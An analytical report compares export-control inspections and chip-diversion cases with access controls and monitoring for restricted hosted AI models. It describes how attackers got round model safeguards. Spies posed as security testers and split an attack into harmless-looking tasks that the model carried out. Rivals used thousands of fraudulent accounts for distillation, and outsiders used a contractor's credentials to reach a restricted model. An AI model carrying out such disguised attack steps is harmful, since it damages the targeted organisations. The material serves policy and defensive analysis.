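The best arrangement is probably to make the firm legally responsible but give access to named people. Each of the 40 team members would have a personal login. Each agent would have its own key and one named employee answerable for it, and the firm would record who can read the agent's results. The provider could then close the account of one careless employee or faulty agent without cutting off the whole firm. The firm would have to keep its list of users up to date, but six changes a year would take little work.

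### Nationality

Export law also depends on the user's nationality, which is harder to establish than identity. Before the June shutdown, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals, according to Quartz. More time would have only partly solved the problem.

A provider normally has little evidence of a user's nationality. A billing address shows where a company is billed, and an internet address shows roughly where a user is connecting from, unless the user hides it. Neither shows that an engineer in Ohio is Canadian. A passport is better evidence, but it does not show whether the engineer is a permanent resident of the United States, who would not need a licence. The provider would also have to collect residence documents or rely on the employer's records.

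The Heckler & Koch case shows the risk of relying on someone else's records to apply a fine-grained restriction. German officials trusted the Mexican authorities to say which states would get the rifles, and the authorities gave whatever answer would secure the licence. An employer that badly wants to use a model has a similar reason to be careless about which employees it counts as American.

Nationality is also a crude measure of risk. A rule against foreign users would exclude a Canadian on the firm's own security team, but it would not stop a foreign intelligence service from recruiting an American or using an American's login. If the aim is to keep a dangerous model from attackers, checking the organisation and its named users achieves more than screening its staff by nationality.

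### Cloud platforms and resellers

Many customers reach a model through another company. Quartz reported that when OpenAI opened the GPT-5.6 preview to 20 partners, Amazon's Bedrock platform was one of the ways to access it. To enforce the restriction on Bedrock, Amazon presumably had to know which of its accounts belonged to approved partners.

Exporters have a similar problem when the importer is not the end user. GAO gives the example of an American company that sells thermal cameras to an Indian firm, which resells them to other Indian firms. With a model, the chain might run from the provider to a cloud platform, then to a software company that builds the model into its product, and then to a bank that uses the product. The provider may know only the platform, while the platform knows who pays for the account, the software company knows the bank, and the bank knows its employees.

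Know-your-customer rules require a bank to identify its own clients, but when it processes payments for another bank's customers, it has to rely on that bank's checks. A model provider could rely in the same way on a cloud platform that resells its model. The contract would need to require the platform to verify each customer to the provider's standard, give every customer a separate identifier that the provider can see, and close an account when the provider asks. For the most dangerous models, the provider could refuse resale and accept only customers it has checked itself.

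### Privacy and exclusion

Identity checks expose every honest applicant to a risk of fraud, because someone has to store or at least handle their documents, and a thief who breaks in can misuse them. For security work, identities combined with logs are even more sensitive. They would be very valuable to an attacker because they would show which people were examining which systems, and perhaps which flaws they had found but not yet fixed.

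A provider can reduce this risk by having a separate company verify the documents and report only the result, and by deleting any copies once the check is complete. But if it makes its records anonymous, it can no longer recognise a banned user who comes back.

Some honest applicants will fail the checks. Their documents may have expired, their names may differ between records, or they may come from a country whose documents the system does not accept. Independent researchers have no employer to vouch for them, and some publish under pseudonyms for good reason. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of whom intend harm. A check that stops five of those ten but wrongly rejects 2% of everyone else also keeps out about 200 honest applicants.

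These rates are invented, but honest applicants will greatly outnumber attackers in almost any open scheme, so even a small error rate excludes many more defenders than attackers. Excluding 200 defenders to stop five attackers would not be worthwhile for a model that helps write patches if anyone can buy a similar model, since the attackers could use that instead. If the model can break into live systems, five attackers could do enough damage to justify excluding the 200 defenders, provided that a person quickly reviews their rejections.

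## Inspections and monitoring after approval

Identity checks and signed promises describe a customer at the time it applies. To find out what happened later, export officials visit some of the buyers and look for the goods. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, which take place after delivery. Auditors have found that some end-use checks established much less than a good rating suggests, and that BIS did not always act on unfavorable results.

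### A post-shipment verification, step by step

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General describes the procedure in its May 2026 audit of checks on goods at risk of reaching Russia and Belarus. Suppose the procedure applies to the radar that an American firm sold to an airport in Malaysia.

BIS issues a targeting strategy each year. Its export compliance specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers and destinations. One of them proposes inspecting the radar, and a supervisor approves the check. The specialist then tries to get from the exporter the licence with its conditions, the invoice, the transport documents and a picture of the product.

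Next, the specialist notifies the Malaysian government, the airport or both. An export control officer, a BIS official stationed at a US embassy, arranges the visit. If no officer covers the country, agents may travel from the United States.

Some governments make inspections difficult. GAO found in 2004 that China had a set procedure for visits and, according to US officials, limited the number of checks each year, whereas Russia and Hong Kong did not require notice of a visit. India had kept inspectors out of some sites until 2003.

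At the airport, the officer looks for the radar and compares it with the paperwork. The guidelines in force in 2004 told inspectors to find out whether the whole shipment was there, whether the buyer was using it as the licence stated, and whether the company's answers were evasive. The officer then recommends one of three ratings:

- Favorable: the airport is using the radar in line with the licence and US rules.
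- Unfavorable: there are signs of a violation, such as a different user or location.
- Unverified: the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the airport refused entry or nobody could say where the radar was.

A supervisor decides the final rating. After an unfavorable check, the specialist must open a lead for investigators and put the company on an internal watch list, which triggers closer screening of future licence applications. After an unverified check, the company also goes on the watch list, and the specialist can nominate it for the public Unverified List.

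### What inspectors checked in 2000–2002

Officials attach conditions to nearly every licence for a risky destination. In a 2004 audit, GAO found conditions on 99% of the 7,680 licences that the Commerce Department had approved over three fiscal years for countries of concern, including China, India, Israel and Russia. The department had 54 standard conditions, such as a ban on military use, and wrote others for particular cases. These might limit how fine a circuit a chipmaking machine could produce, or allow a buyer to use a chemical only for making medicines.

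The department checked 428 of these licences, or 5.6%, and rated 82% of the checks favorable. GAO read the reports on all 428, surveyed the 35 agents who had taken part in checks, and visited or interviewed 25 foreign companies.

Nine of the companies said that the American officials had not asked about the conditions. Five had a copy of the conditions, and another 13 knew that there were conditions but had no document listing them. When GAO asked one Indian company for its licence conditions, the company gave GAO the sales contract.

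Many inspectors lacked the training to judge compliance. Of the 26 agents who replied to the survey, more than three-quarters had received no training in electronics, telecommunications, information security and several other fields. Together, these fields accounted for 89% of the checks. Most agents found computers and machine tools easy to assess, but not software or toxic chemicals. For one licence, the department gave engineers a day's training on the chipmaking tools they would inspect in China, and the engineers confirmed that the company had kept to the licence conditions. The department planned to offer its agents a one-day course from November 2003.

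Inspectors also rated 62 checks favorable without anyone inspecting the item, more than one in six of all the favorable ratings. In January 2003, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal cameras for sales demonstrations. All but one were out in the field, but the agents accepted the company's account of them and rated the check favorable.

About a quarter of the 428 checks took place at the importer's office instead of the end user's. GAO pointed out in 2025 that a visit to a middleman may confirm only that the middleman passed the goods on properly.

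The Commerce Department objected that GAO expected too much from these visits, but in its own guidance the department called them the first line of defence after export.

### The two audits of 2026

Twenty-two years later, the inspector general examined the checks that BIS had made in fiscal 2022 and 2023 to keep American goods out of Russia and Belarus. Of 676 checks, BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. The auditors reviewed 157 files, including every unfavorable and unverified case, and interviewed the eight specialists who had chosen the checks.

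The specialists had no common method. One searched for shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Most did not know about or use the guide that defines a high-risk transaction, and none had made a risk assessment. They searched millions of shipping records by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

In 111 of the 157 cases, BIS's case system did not contain the supporting documents, and for seven checks nobody could find any documents, not even the inspector's report. Supervisors had often decided the final rating without seeing the photographs or shipping papers.

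Follow-up was also poor. BIS had not opened a lead for seven of the 38 unfavorable checks. After the 94 unverified checks, it left 15 parties off the watch list and added another 19 only when the auditors asked about them. Adding one party took 706 days. An inspector recommended adding a Hong Kong buyer to the Unverified List because the buyer had not responded and had no premises in the city, but nobody nominated it.

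BIS replied that almost 20% of the Russia-related checks were unfavorable or unverified, which it said showed that the checks worked. Only 38 checks, or about one in 18, found signs of a violation. The unverified checks identified buyers that BIS could not vouch for, but that information is useful only if it reaches the people who review the next application.

In June, the inspector general published a second report, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). It covers post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong that BIS approved from fiscal 2020 to 2024.

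| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 |

BIS had left 99 of the 642 cases open, and for 23 of those, involving goods worth about $1.75 million, it had never carried out the visit. Half of the other 76 cases had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of the problem from the auditors, who blamed weak oversight and a lack of quality controls. A BIS supervisor attributed this partly to the case system, which cannot send reminders, so supervisors have to open each file to see whether it is overdue. BIS agreed to improve its monitoring but disputed the finding that its enforcement in China was inadequate, saying that visits are only one part of enforcement.

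The 642 verifications equal about one for every 14,600 exports. GAO's figure for 2000–2002 was one for every 18 licences. These rates are not comparable, because GAO counted only licensed deals with countries of concern, while the inspector general counted every export to China and Hong Kong. Most American exports need no licence from BIS. BIS made a similar objection to the Russia audit, noting that shipments of farm produce don't need to be inspected for national security reasons. BIS is right that total exports are the wrong denominator, but it also refused to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, so there is no better figure to judge it by.

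### Blue Lantern and the European schemes

The State Department, which licenses weapons and other defence goods, runs its own checks under the name Blue Lantern. It closed more than 350 cases in fiscal 2025 and found 27% of them unfavorable, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The year before, more than a third were unfavorable, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*.

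The most common cause in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In 20 cases officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that a company existed.

This looks far worse than BIS's record on Russia partly because the two agencies define their ratings differently. The National Law Review explains that Blue Lantern counts a check as unfavorable if officials cannot verify the facts, whereas BIS would call that check unverified. The fairer comparison is therefore between Blue Lantern's 27% and BIS's "almost 20%". Both agencies also choose suspicious cases to check, so neither figure shows how common diversion is among all buyers.

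Blue Lantern covered around 1% of licences or applications in 2020. Governments also struggle to deal with the violations they know about. In *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), GAO reported that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations by foreign governments that had received American arms. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, and it could not show GAO that it had decided whether most of the known incidents needed reporting.

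Few European countries inspect their arms exports abroad. Switzerland has been able to reserve the right to do so since 2012, and had made 65 visits in 40 countries by the end of 2024, according to SECO's *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial im Jahr 2024* (2025). That year it approved 1,914 export applications and carried out inspections in six countries.

Before Germany licenses small arms exports to a government outside the EU, NATO and a few close partners, that government must agree to a later inspection. If it then refuses the inspection, Germany will in principle stop supplying it with weapons until the problem is resolved (Bundesregierung, 2026). German officials visited state buyers in Indonesia, India, Singapore and Brazil in 2025.

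Advance consent to inspections does not guarantee access. When Swiss inspectors went to Jordan in February 2025, they were not allowed to see some of the weapons and found "no trace" of others, according to Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors*. The Swiss parliament has since relaxed the law so that some buyers no longer have to promise to keep the weapons, which would remove the basis for inspecting them. Opponents collected 75,000 signatures for a national vote on the change.

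### The chance of catching a diverter

A small share of checks can still catch someone who diverts goods repeatedly. If officials check each licence with probability p, and choose at random, a single diverted licence escapes with probability 1 − p. All of n diverted licences escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that officials check at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At GAO's rate, p is 428/7,680, or 0.056. For 12 diverted licences the result is 1 − 0.944¹², which is about 50%.

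BIS targets its checks rather than choosing licences at random. In GAO's sample, 72% of the checks involved technologies that would greatly help a weapons programme. Suppose officials regard a tenth of the 7,680 licences as high-risk and spend 80% of their checks on them. They would check 45% of the high-risk licences and 1.2% of the rest.

| Diverted licences | Random selection | All in the high-risk group | All in the other group |
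|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% | 1% |
| 5 | 25% | 95% | 6% |
| 12 | 50% | over 99% | 14% |
| 40 | 90% | over 99% | 39% |

Targeting suspicious cases works very well if officials know where diversion happens. But a smuggler who learns what they look for can move to the cases they don't target, where targeted checks give much less protection than the same number of random checks would. An inspectorate should therefore make some of its checks at random. These would also let it estimate how common violations are, which neither BIS nor the State Department can do from checks on suspicious cases.

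The formula also holds only if officials pick each licence for inspection independently. If one front company holds all 12 licences and officials pick companies instead, the company may either avoid inspection entirely or lose all of them after one visit.

A check can also miss diversion. If an inspector recognises it with probability q, the chance of catching at least one case becomes 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ. With q at one half, the chance for 12 licences falls from 50% to 29%. Nobody has measured q, but the 62 favorable ratings for unseen goods suggest it was well below 1. A buyer with two weeks' notice may be able to borrow the goods back for the visit, and a buyer who passes can still sell them the next day.

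### Logs in place of visits

With hosted access, the provider's filters and account reviews can cover every request, so p can be close to 1. These checks require no travel, notice to the customer or permission from a foreign government. It is harder to raise q, the chance of recognising misuse in what the provider sees.

Two cases that Anthropic published in 2025 give some idea of what this monitoring catches. Its August 2025 threat intelligence report described a criminal who used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic banned the accounts, but only after the criminal had attacked the victims.

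In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out the scale of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. An export inspector would probably need about that long just to schedule a visit.

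Such reports cover only the misuse that a provider detected, so they cannot be used to estimate q without knowing how many similar operations went unnoticed. They do show that monitoring can uncover a large operation that sends many requests, though some damage may occur before it is detected.

### Seeing a request and knowing its purpose

The spies in the November case told the model that they worked for a security company and were testing a client's defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. Anthropic had all of these requests on its servers, but the model still carried out many of them.

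The hypothetical hospital network may send the same request for an exploit as a ransomware gang would, and the exploit will also work on any other hospital that runs the same software.

Besides checking identities and comparing requests with the stated purpose, a provider could ask for evidence that the customer controls the target. The hospitals could list their servers and place a code from the provider on each one. The provider could then block the model's own tools from connecting to any other machine, but an employee could still copy the exploit and run it elsewhere.

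False alarms limit how closely a provider can monitor approved customers. Suppose 100 approved organisations each send 10,000 requests a day, mostly through automated agents. Ten of the million requests are part of an attack, and a filter flags nine of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, reviewers get about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine are real. At ten minutes each, reviewing the alerts would take 21 people working full time, with over 99% of their time spent on honest customers. The false alarm rate could easily be higher in security work.

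Reviewing accounts is more practical than reviewing single requests. One request to examine a login page means little, but an account that examines the login pages of 40 unrelated companies in a night needs an explanation. With 100 customers, a reviewer can also call the customer and ask, which is impossible for a service with millions of anonymous users.

An attacker who finds a wording that gets past the filter can reuse it. The chances of detection are then no longer independent, and the formula for repeated offences overestimates the chance of detection. If a filter catches one harmful request in 20 and each attempt is independent, it has a 46% chance of catching at least one of 12. That chance could be close to zero if the attacker repeats a wording that works.

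### Retention and confidentiality

A provider can investigate an old request only if it still has the record. OpenAI's standard policy in 2025 was to keep API content for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and some customers could arrange for it to keep none. An attacker needs about seven weeks to find a flaw and turn it into a working exploit, based on the averages that Landolt and colleagues calculated for Mythos Preview. A provider with a 30-day limit would therefore delete the first requests about the flaw before the exploit was finished.

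Customers have good reasons to want short limits on how long their requests are kept. A hospital's requests may contain patient data, a bank's may contain its source code, and both may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Some customers may also have promised their own clients that no outsider will keep such material.

If a provider keeps no record of a customer's activity, a filter can still work because it checks each request as it arrives. But nobody can review three months of activity when the police find an exploit, or check who else has used a new method of attack when reviewers discover one. In BIS's terms, such a customer would often be unverified.

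For a restricted model, a reasonable compromise would be for the provider to keep full, encrypted records for long enough to cover the development of an exploit, perhaps six months. Staff would open them only after an alert or a formal request, and the system would log each access. The provider could keep less sensitive data, such as the time, the account and the filter's score, for longer. A customer that cannot accept these terms could use a less dangerous model.

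The customer could also store the records itself and show them to an inspector on request. This would protect confidentiality better, but the company under inspection would control the evidence, which is also a weakness of export inspections.

### Who checks the provider

GAO's 2025 audit described a conflict of interest that model providers also have. BIS has no dedicated inspectors in some regions where firearms are likely to be diverted, so it may ask the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, to do the inspections. That agency's main job is to promote American exports. Its staff might introduce an American gunmaker to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor, which could damage the sale they had helped arrange. GAO found no guidance on keeping the two roles separate.

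A provider that monitors its own customers is in a similar position, and those customers also pay it, so it has little reason to look closely at a large customer's barely plausible explanation. Fear of prosecution or public scandal gives it a reason to investigate, but only if someone outside the company is likely to find out. A provider can reduce this conflict of interest by letting people whose pay does not depend on sales decide whether to close an account.

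An outside auditor could read a random sample of accounts, including some that never triggered an alert, and check whether the provider followed up each alert on time. It could also measure q directly by staging attacks through approved accounts. If the provider noticed 150 of 200 staged attacks, the estimate for q would be 75%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Real attackers may behave differently from the auditors, so the true figure could be lower. This would still be better evidence than BIS has about its own visits.

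The auditors would need access to sensitive records, so customers would have to agree to the audits in their contracts, much as buyers of German rifles agree to later inspections. The auditors would also need technical skills that most of the Commerce Department's inspectors lacked in 2002.

Providers can avoid some of BIS's failures with fairly simple software. A case-management system can send a reminder when an alert has been open for five days, and suspend an account if the customer has not answered a question within ten days. Managers would still have to supervise the work. The inspector general found that BIS had not supervised its checks in China and Hong Kong well enough.

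Visits would still be useful for checking things that logs do not record, such as who uses the approved logins, where the customer stores its exploits and whether an outside contractor can access them. BIS made 1,840 visits in fiscal 2025. At that rate, an inspectorate could visit each of the roughly 100 organisations on the Mythos 5 list every month, but if there were 100,000 customers, it could visit fewer than 2% of them in a year.

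## Diversion through approved customers and intermediaries

A post-shipment visit starts with the buyer named in the paperwork, but diverted goods have usually been sent elsewhere by then. The fullest recent record of how goods are diverted concerns Nvidia's advanced AI chips, which nobody may send from the United States to China without a licence. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five US prosecutions with 14 defendants in total. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, but much of what prosecutors allege remains unproven.

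These cases and several press investigations show four ways that restricted chips, or their benefits, have reached unapproved users. Each has a counterpart in hosted access.

| Route | With chips | With a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Front company | A firm with no real business buys for someone else | False accounts |
| Transshipment | The goods pass through a country that attracts less scrutiny | Resellers that pass on requests through their own accounts |
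| Resale by a real customer | A genuine buyer ships on what it bought | Shared logins, or a contractor who lets outsiders in |
| Use at a distance | The chips stay where they are and a foreign company rents them | The model stays where it is and the customer passes on its answers |

### Front companies and false accounts

Janford Realtor bought Nvidia chips, but federal prosecutors in Tampa say it had never completed a property deal. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* reported that the accused men sent about 400 A100 chips abroad in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, which contained ten supercomputers with newer H100 chips and 50 separate H200 chips. Investigators also found more than $3.8 million in wire transfers from China. According to Fortune (2025), the route ran from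 Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand, so this front company also relied on transshipment.

A seller who asked an estate agent why it needed 400 AI chips might have stopped the scheme at the start.

The equivalent for a hosted model is an account in a false name. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese AI developers of getting round this ban with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which the developers allegedly used for distillation:

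- MiniMax: over 13 million
- Moonshot AI: over 3.4 million
- DeepSeek: over 150,000.

That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would have done little to stop the copying. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of variations on the same request.

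Anthropic says it identified the developers with "high confidence" from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same users on their own platforms. It says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check the logs, and Anthropic competes with all three developers. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint to a House committee, saying DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

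Fortune (2026) reported a debate about how to distinguish illicit distillation from normal industry practice. Anthropic accepts that developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. But if the accounts were fraudulent, the users broke Anthropic's terms whatever they did with the answers.

Customer-by-customer approval works better against false accounts than against any other route of diversion, because 24,000 false accounts could not get onto a list of 100 named organisations. An attacker would need a front company that convinced the officials, or would have to go through a customer already on the list. Honest applicants also face more checks. Anthropic, for example, tightened verification for education, security research and start-ups after finding that fraudsters most often exploited its access routes for those groups.

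### Transshipment and resellers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with trying to send controlled chips to China through Thailand. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an order worth about $170 million, placed with a California hardware company, for 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips. The paperwork named Thai firms as the buyers. The plan failed, and Nvidia said in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* that the would-be smugglers had not passed its vetting and had received no chips from it.

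In a Los Angeles case, the goods left the United States with valid-looking papers for Malaysia or Singapore. EconoTimes reported that neither destination required a licence at the time, so no licensing officer had a reason to check the buyer. In November 2026 BIS extended its licence requirement to both countries.

A reseller of model access has the same role as the intermediate country. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developers bought access from commercial proxy services, which open accounts with an AI provider and pass on other people's requests. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. It spread its traffic across Anthropic's own interface and the cloud platforms that offer Claude. When Anthropic closed an account, the network opened another.

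A short list of approved customers helps at that last step. A proxy service that loses an approved account can't quickly replace it, because the replacement would need approval too. The list protects less if an approved customer is itself an intermediary with a legitimate business, such as a software company that builds the model into its product. Its traffic is supposed to come from many different people, so a few extra users would be hard to notice.

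### Resale by a real customer

The largest chip case involves servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. The company allegedly then had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

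The alleged scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The charges became public almost two and a half years later, when a court unsealed them on 19 March 2026, a date Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) takes from the case file.

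Two sets of inspectors visited the buyer in that time. Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors say the team was looking at non-working replicas. In December the conspirators prepared some of the same replicas for an inspection by the Commerce Department, and surveillance cameras filmed them doing so. Even an accurate count in August would have come three months after the $510 million worth of servers had left.

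The buyer lacked the capacity to store or use what it was ordering, according to the indictment quoted in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. That mismatch was visible from the orders alone. BIS eventually put a hold on shipments to the buyer, long before the charges became public.

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported that a contractor in the scheme pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and the former manager of its Taiwan office is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

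If the charges are true, people at the seller helped the buyer deceive the seller's own compliance staff. An AI provider has the same weakness, because a sales manager could vouch for a customer who should not have access.

A buyer with an obvious use for the goods is harder to judge. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, rents out computing power, so it has good reason to own tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI cites press findings that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and BIS agents visited in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month.

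The Department of Justice (2026) commented on the investigation while it was still open, which is unusual. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) noted that no charges against Megaspeed had been reported as of 11 November 2026. A gap of 50,000 processors is a strong reason to investigate, but some of them could have been in storage or in transit when Nvidia counted.

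### The contractor who let outsiders into Mythos Preview

Customers can pass on access to a hosted model without shipping anything. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models helped them, and that they used this person's credentials. Fortune (2026) adds that they guessed where to find the model partly from information that hackers had taken from another company.

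The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It had been using the model regularly, though apparently not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's systems, according to The Next Web.

Shared credentials and a weak contractor were enough to get past one of the most restrictive lists of the year on its first day. The contractor was not a launch partner. Evaluators, cloud engineers and the provider's own staff need access to a model before any customer does, and a list of approved customers leaves them out. A government that reviews only the customers may therefore miss some of the people most able to leak the model.

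Because the outsiders never had the model's weights, Anthropic could at least end their access by closing one route.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the combined computing capacity of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the central estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power.

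Epoch calculated its estimate in two ways. The first starts with alleged cases of diversion, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowers that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of all diversion. The resulting median is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

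Epoch's other calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. The median is about 700,000. Epoch combines the two results and gives more weight to the one based on alleged cases, because some of those cases include exact quantities.

The detection rate matters most to the estimate. Firm evidence of 100,000 smuggled chips would imply a true total of 125,000 if investigators had found 80% of all smuggling, but a million if they had found 10%. Epoch considers rates across roughly this range. It bases its central figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips.

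| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Two of these three estimates rely on the third, so they do not independently confirm one another. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, based its estimate on press reports and online listings, and it calls the stock figures in its 132 listings patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, built on the CNAS figure to cover 2025, and Epoch took its assumptions about dealers largely from CNAS.

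Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' records often differ for innocent reasons, such as a shipment changing destination at sea, but a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain that way, particularly when several prosecutions describe the same route.

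New cases have appeared since Epoch published its estimate. In October 2026, federal agents arrested a California business owner accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (see Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). Not every diverted server reaches China. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of the 130 servers in one of their cases did.

### Use at a distance

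None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that US rules generally allowed such rentals. BIS's November chip rule has since restricted rentals of large amounts of computing power.

BIS guidance of May 2026 confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips applies to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries, even if the buyer itself is located elsewhere (BIS (2026)). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reported on a CBS News investigation that November, which found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. The published findings do not give a reliable total.

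When a customer's rental ends, the chips stay in the data centre, but the customer keeps the model it trained on them. An inspector could not detect this by counting chips.

### Why outputs are the hard case

The answers of a hosted model leave in the same way, and they keep their value after the provider closes the account.

A description of a software flaw can fit into a short email. It stays valuable until the software's users install a patch, which happens about 19 weeks after a defender starts work, based on averages Landolt and colleagues calculated for Mythos Preview. If an employee of an approved bank sells such a description, the buyer doesn't need an account. An exploit, unlike a diverted server, has no serial number, and people can find the same flaw independently, so investigators may be unable to prove that the model was involved.

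Capabilities copied through distillation remain available after the customer loses access. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Closing the accounts could prevent further copying, but MiniMax would keep every answer it had already collected. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards. If the developer of a copied model publishes its weights, the model can spread without any accounts.

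It is uncertain how much a rival gains this way. Anthropic writes that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The company uses this argument to defend export controls, which it has long supported. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges seem unlikely to explain much of its progress, though they could improve a particular skill. MiniMax's 13 million are a more plausible source of broad gains.

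A rule against sharing any outputs would defeat the purpose of early access. If the hypothetical hospital network finds a flaw in its patient-record system, it has to tell the company that makes the system. That company may need help from a contractor, and outsiders who study its patch will be able to see where the flaw was. Officials can tell customers to report flaws only to the software's maker and not to share working exploits outside their own organization. But officials would be relying on the customer's promise, as with an end-user certificate, because the AI provider cannot see the customer's email.

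### The chance of at least one leak

Approving more customers makes a leak more likely. Suppose each of n approved customers has a probability p of leaking the model during a given period, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for the chance of catching a repeat diverter.

If p is 1%, the result is about 18% for 20 customers (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 63% for 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

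| Customers | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, the first GPT-5.6 list | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 100, roughly the Mythos 5 list | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 200, Glasswing after its expansion | 18% | 87% | over 99% |

The 1% is an illustration, since nobody has measured how often approved customers leak. In the table, 200 careful customers at 0.1% each are no riskier together than 20 ordinary ones at 1% each. Officials can therefore offset the risk of a longer list by choosing customers with better security, if they can identify them.

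Real customers do not all carry the same risk, and removing the few riskiest reduces the chance of a leak far more than shortening the list at random. Suppose 90 of the 100 customers have a 0.2% chance of leaking and the other ten have an 8.2% chance, which keeps the average at 1%. The overall chance of a leak is then about 65%, close to the 63% when every customer is at 1%. Removing the ten risky customers cuts it to about 16%, whereas removing ten customers from the uniform list cuts it only to about 60%.

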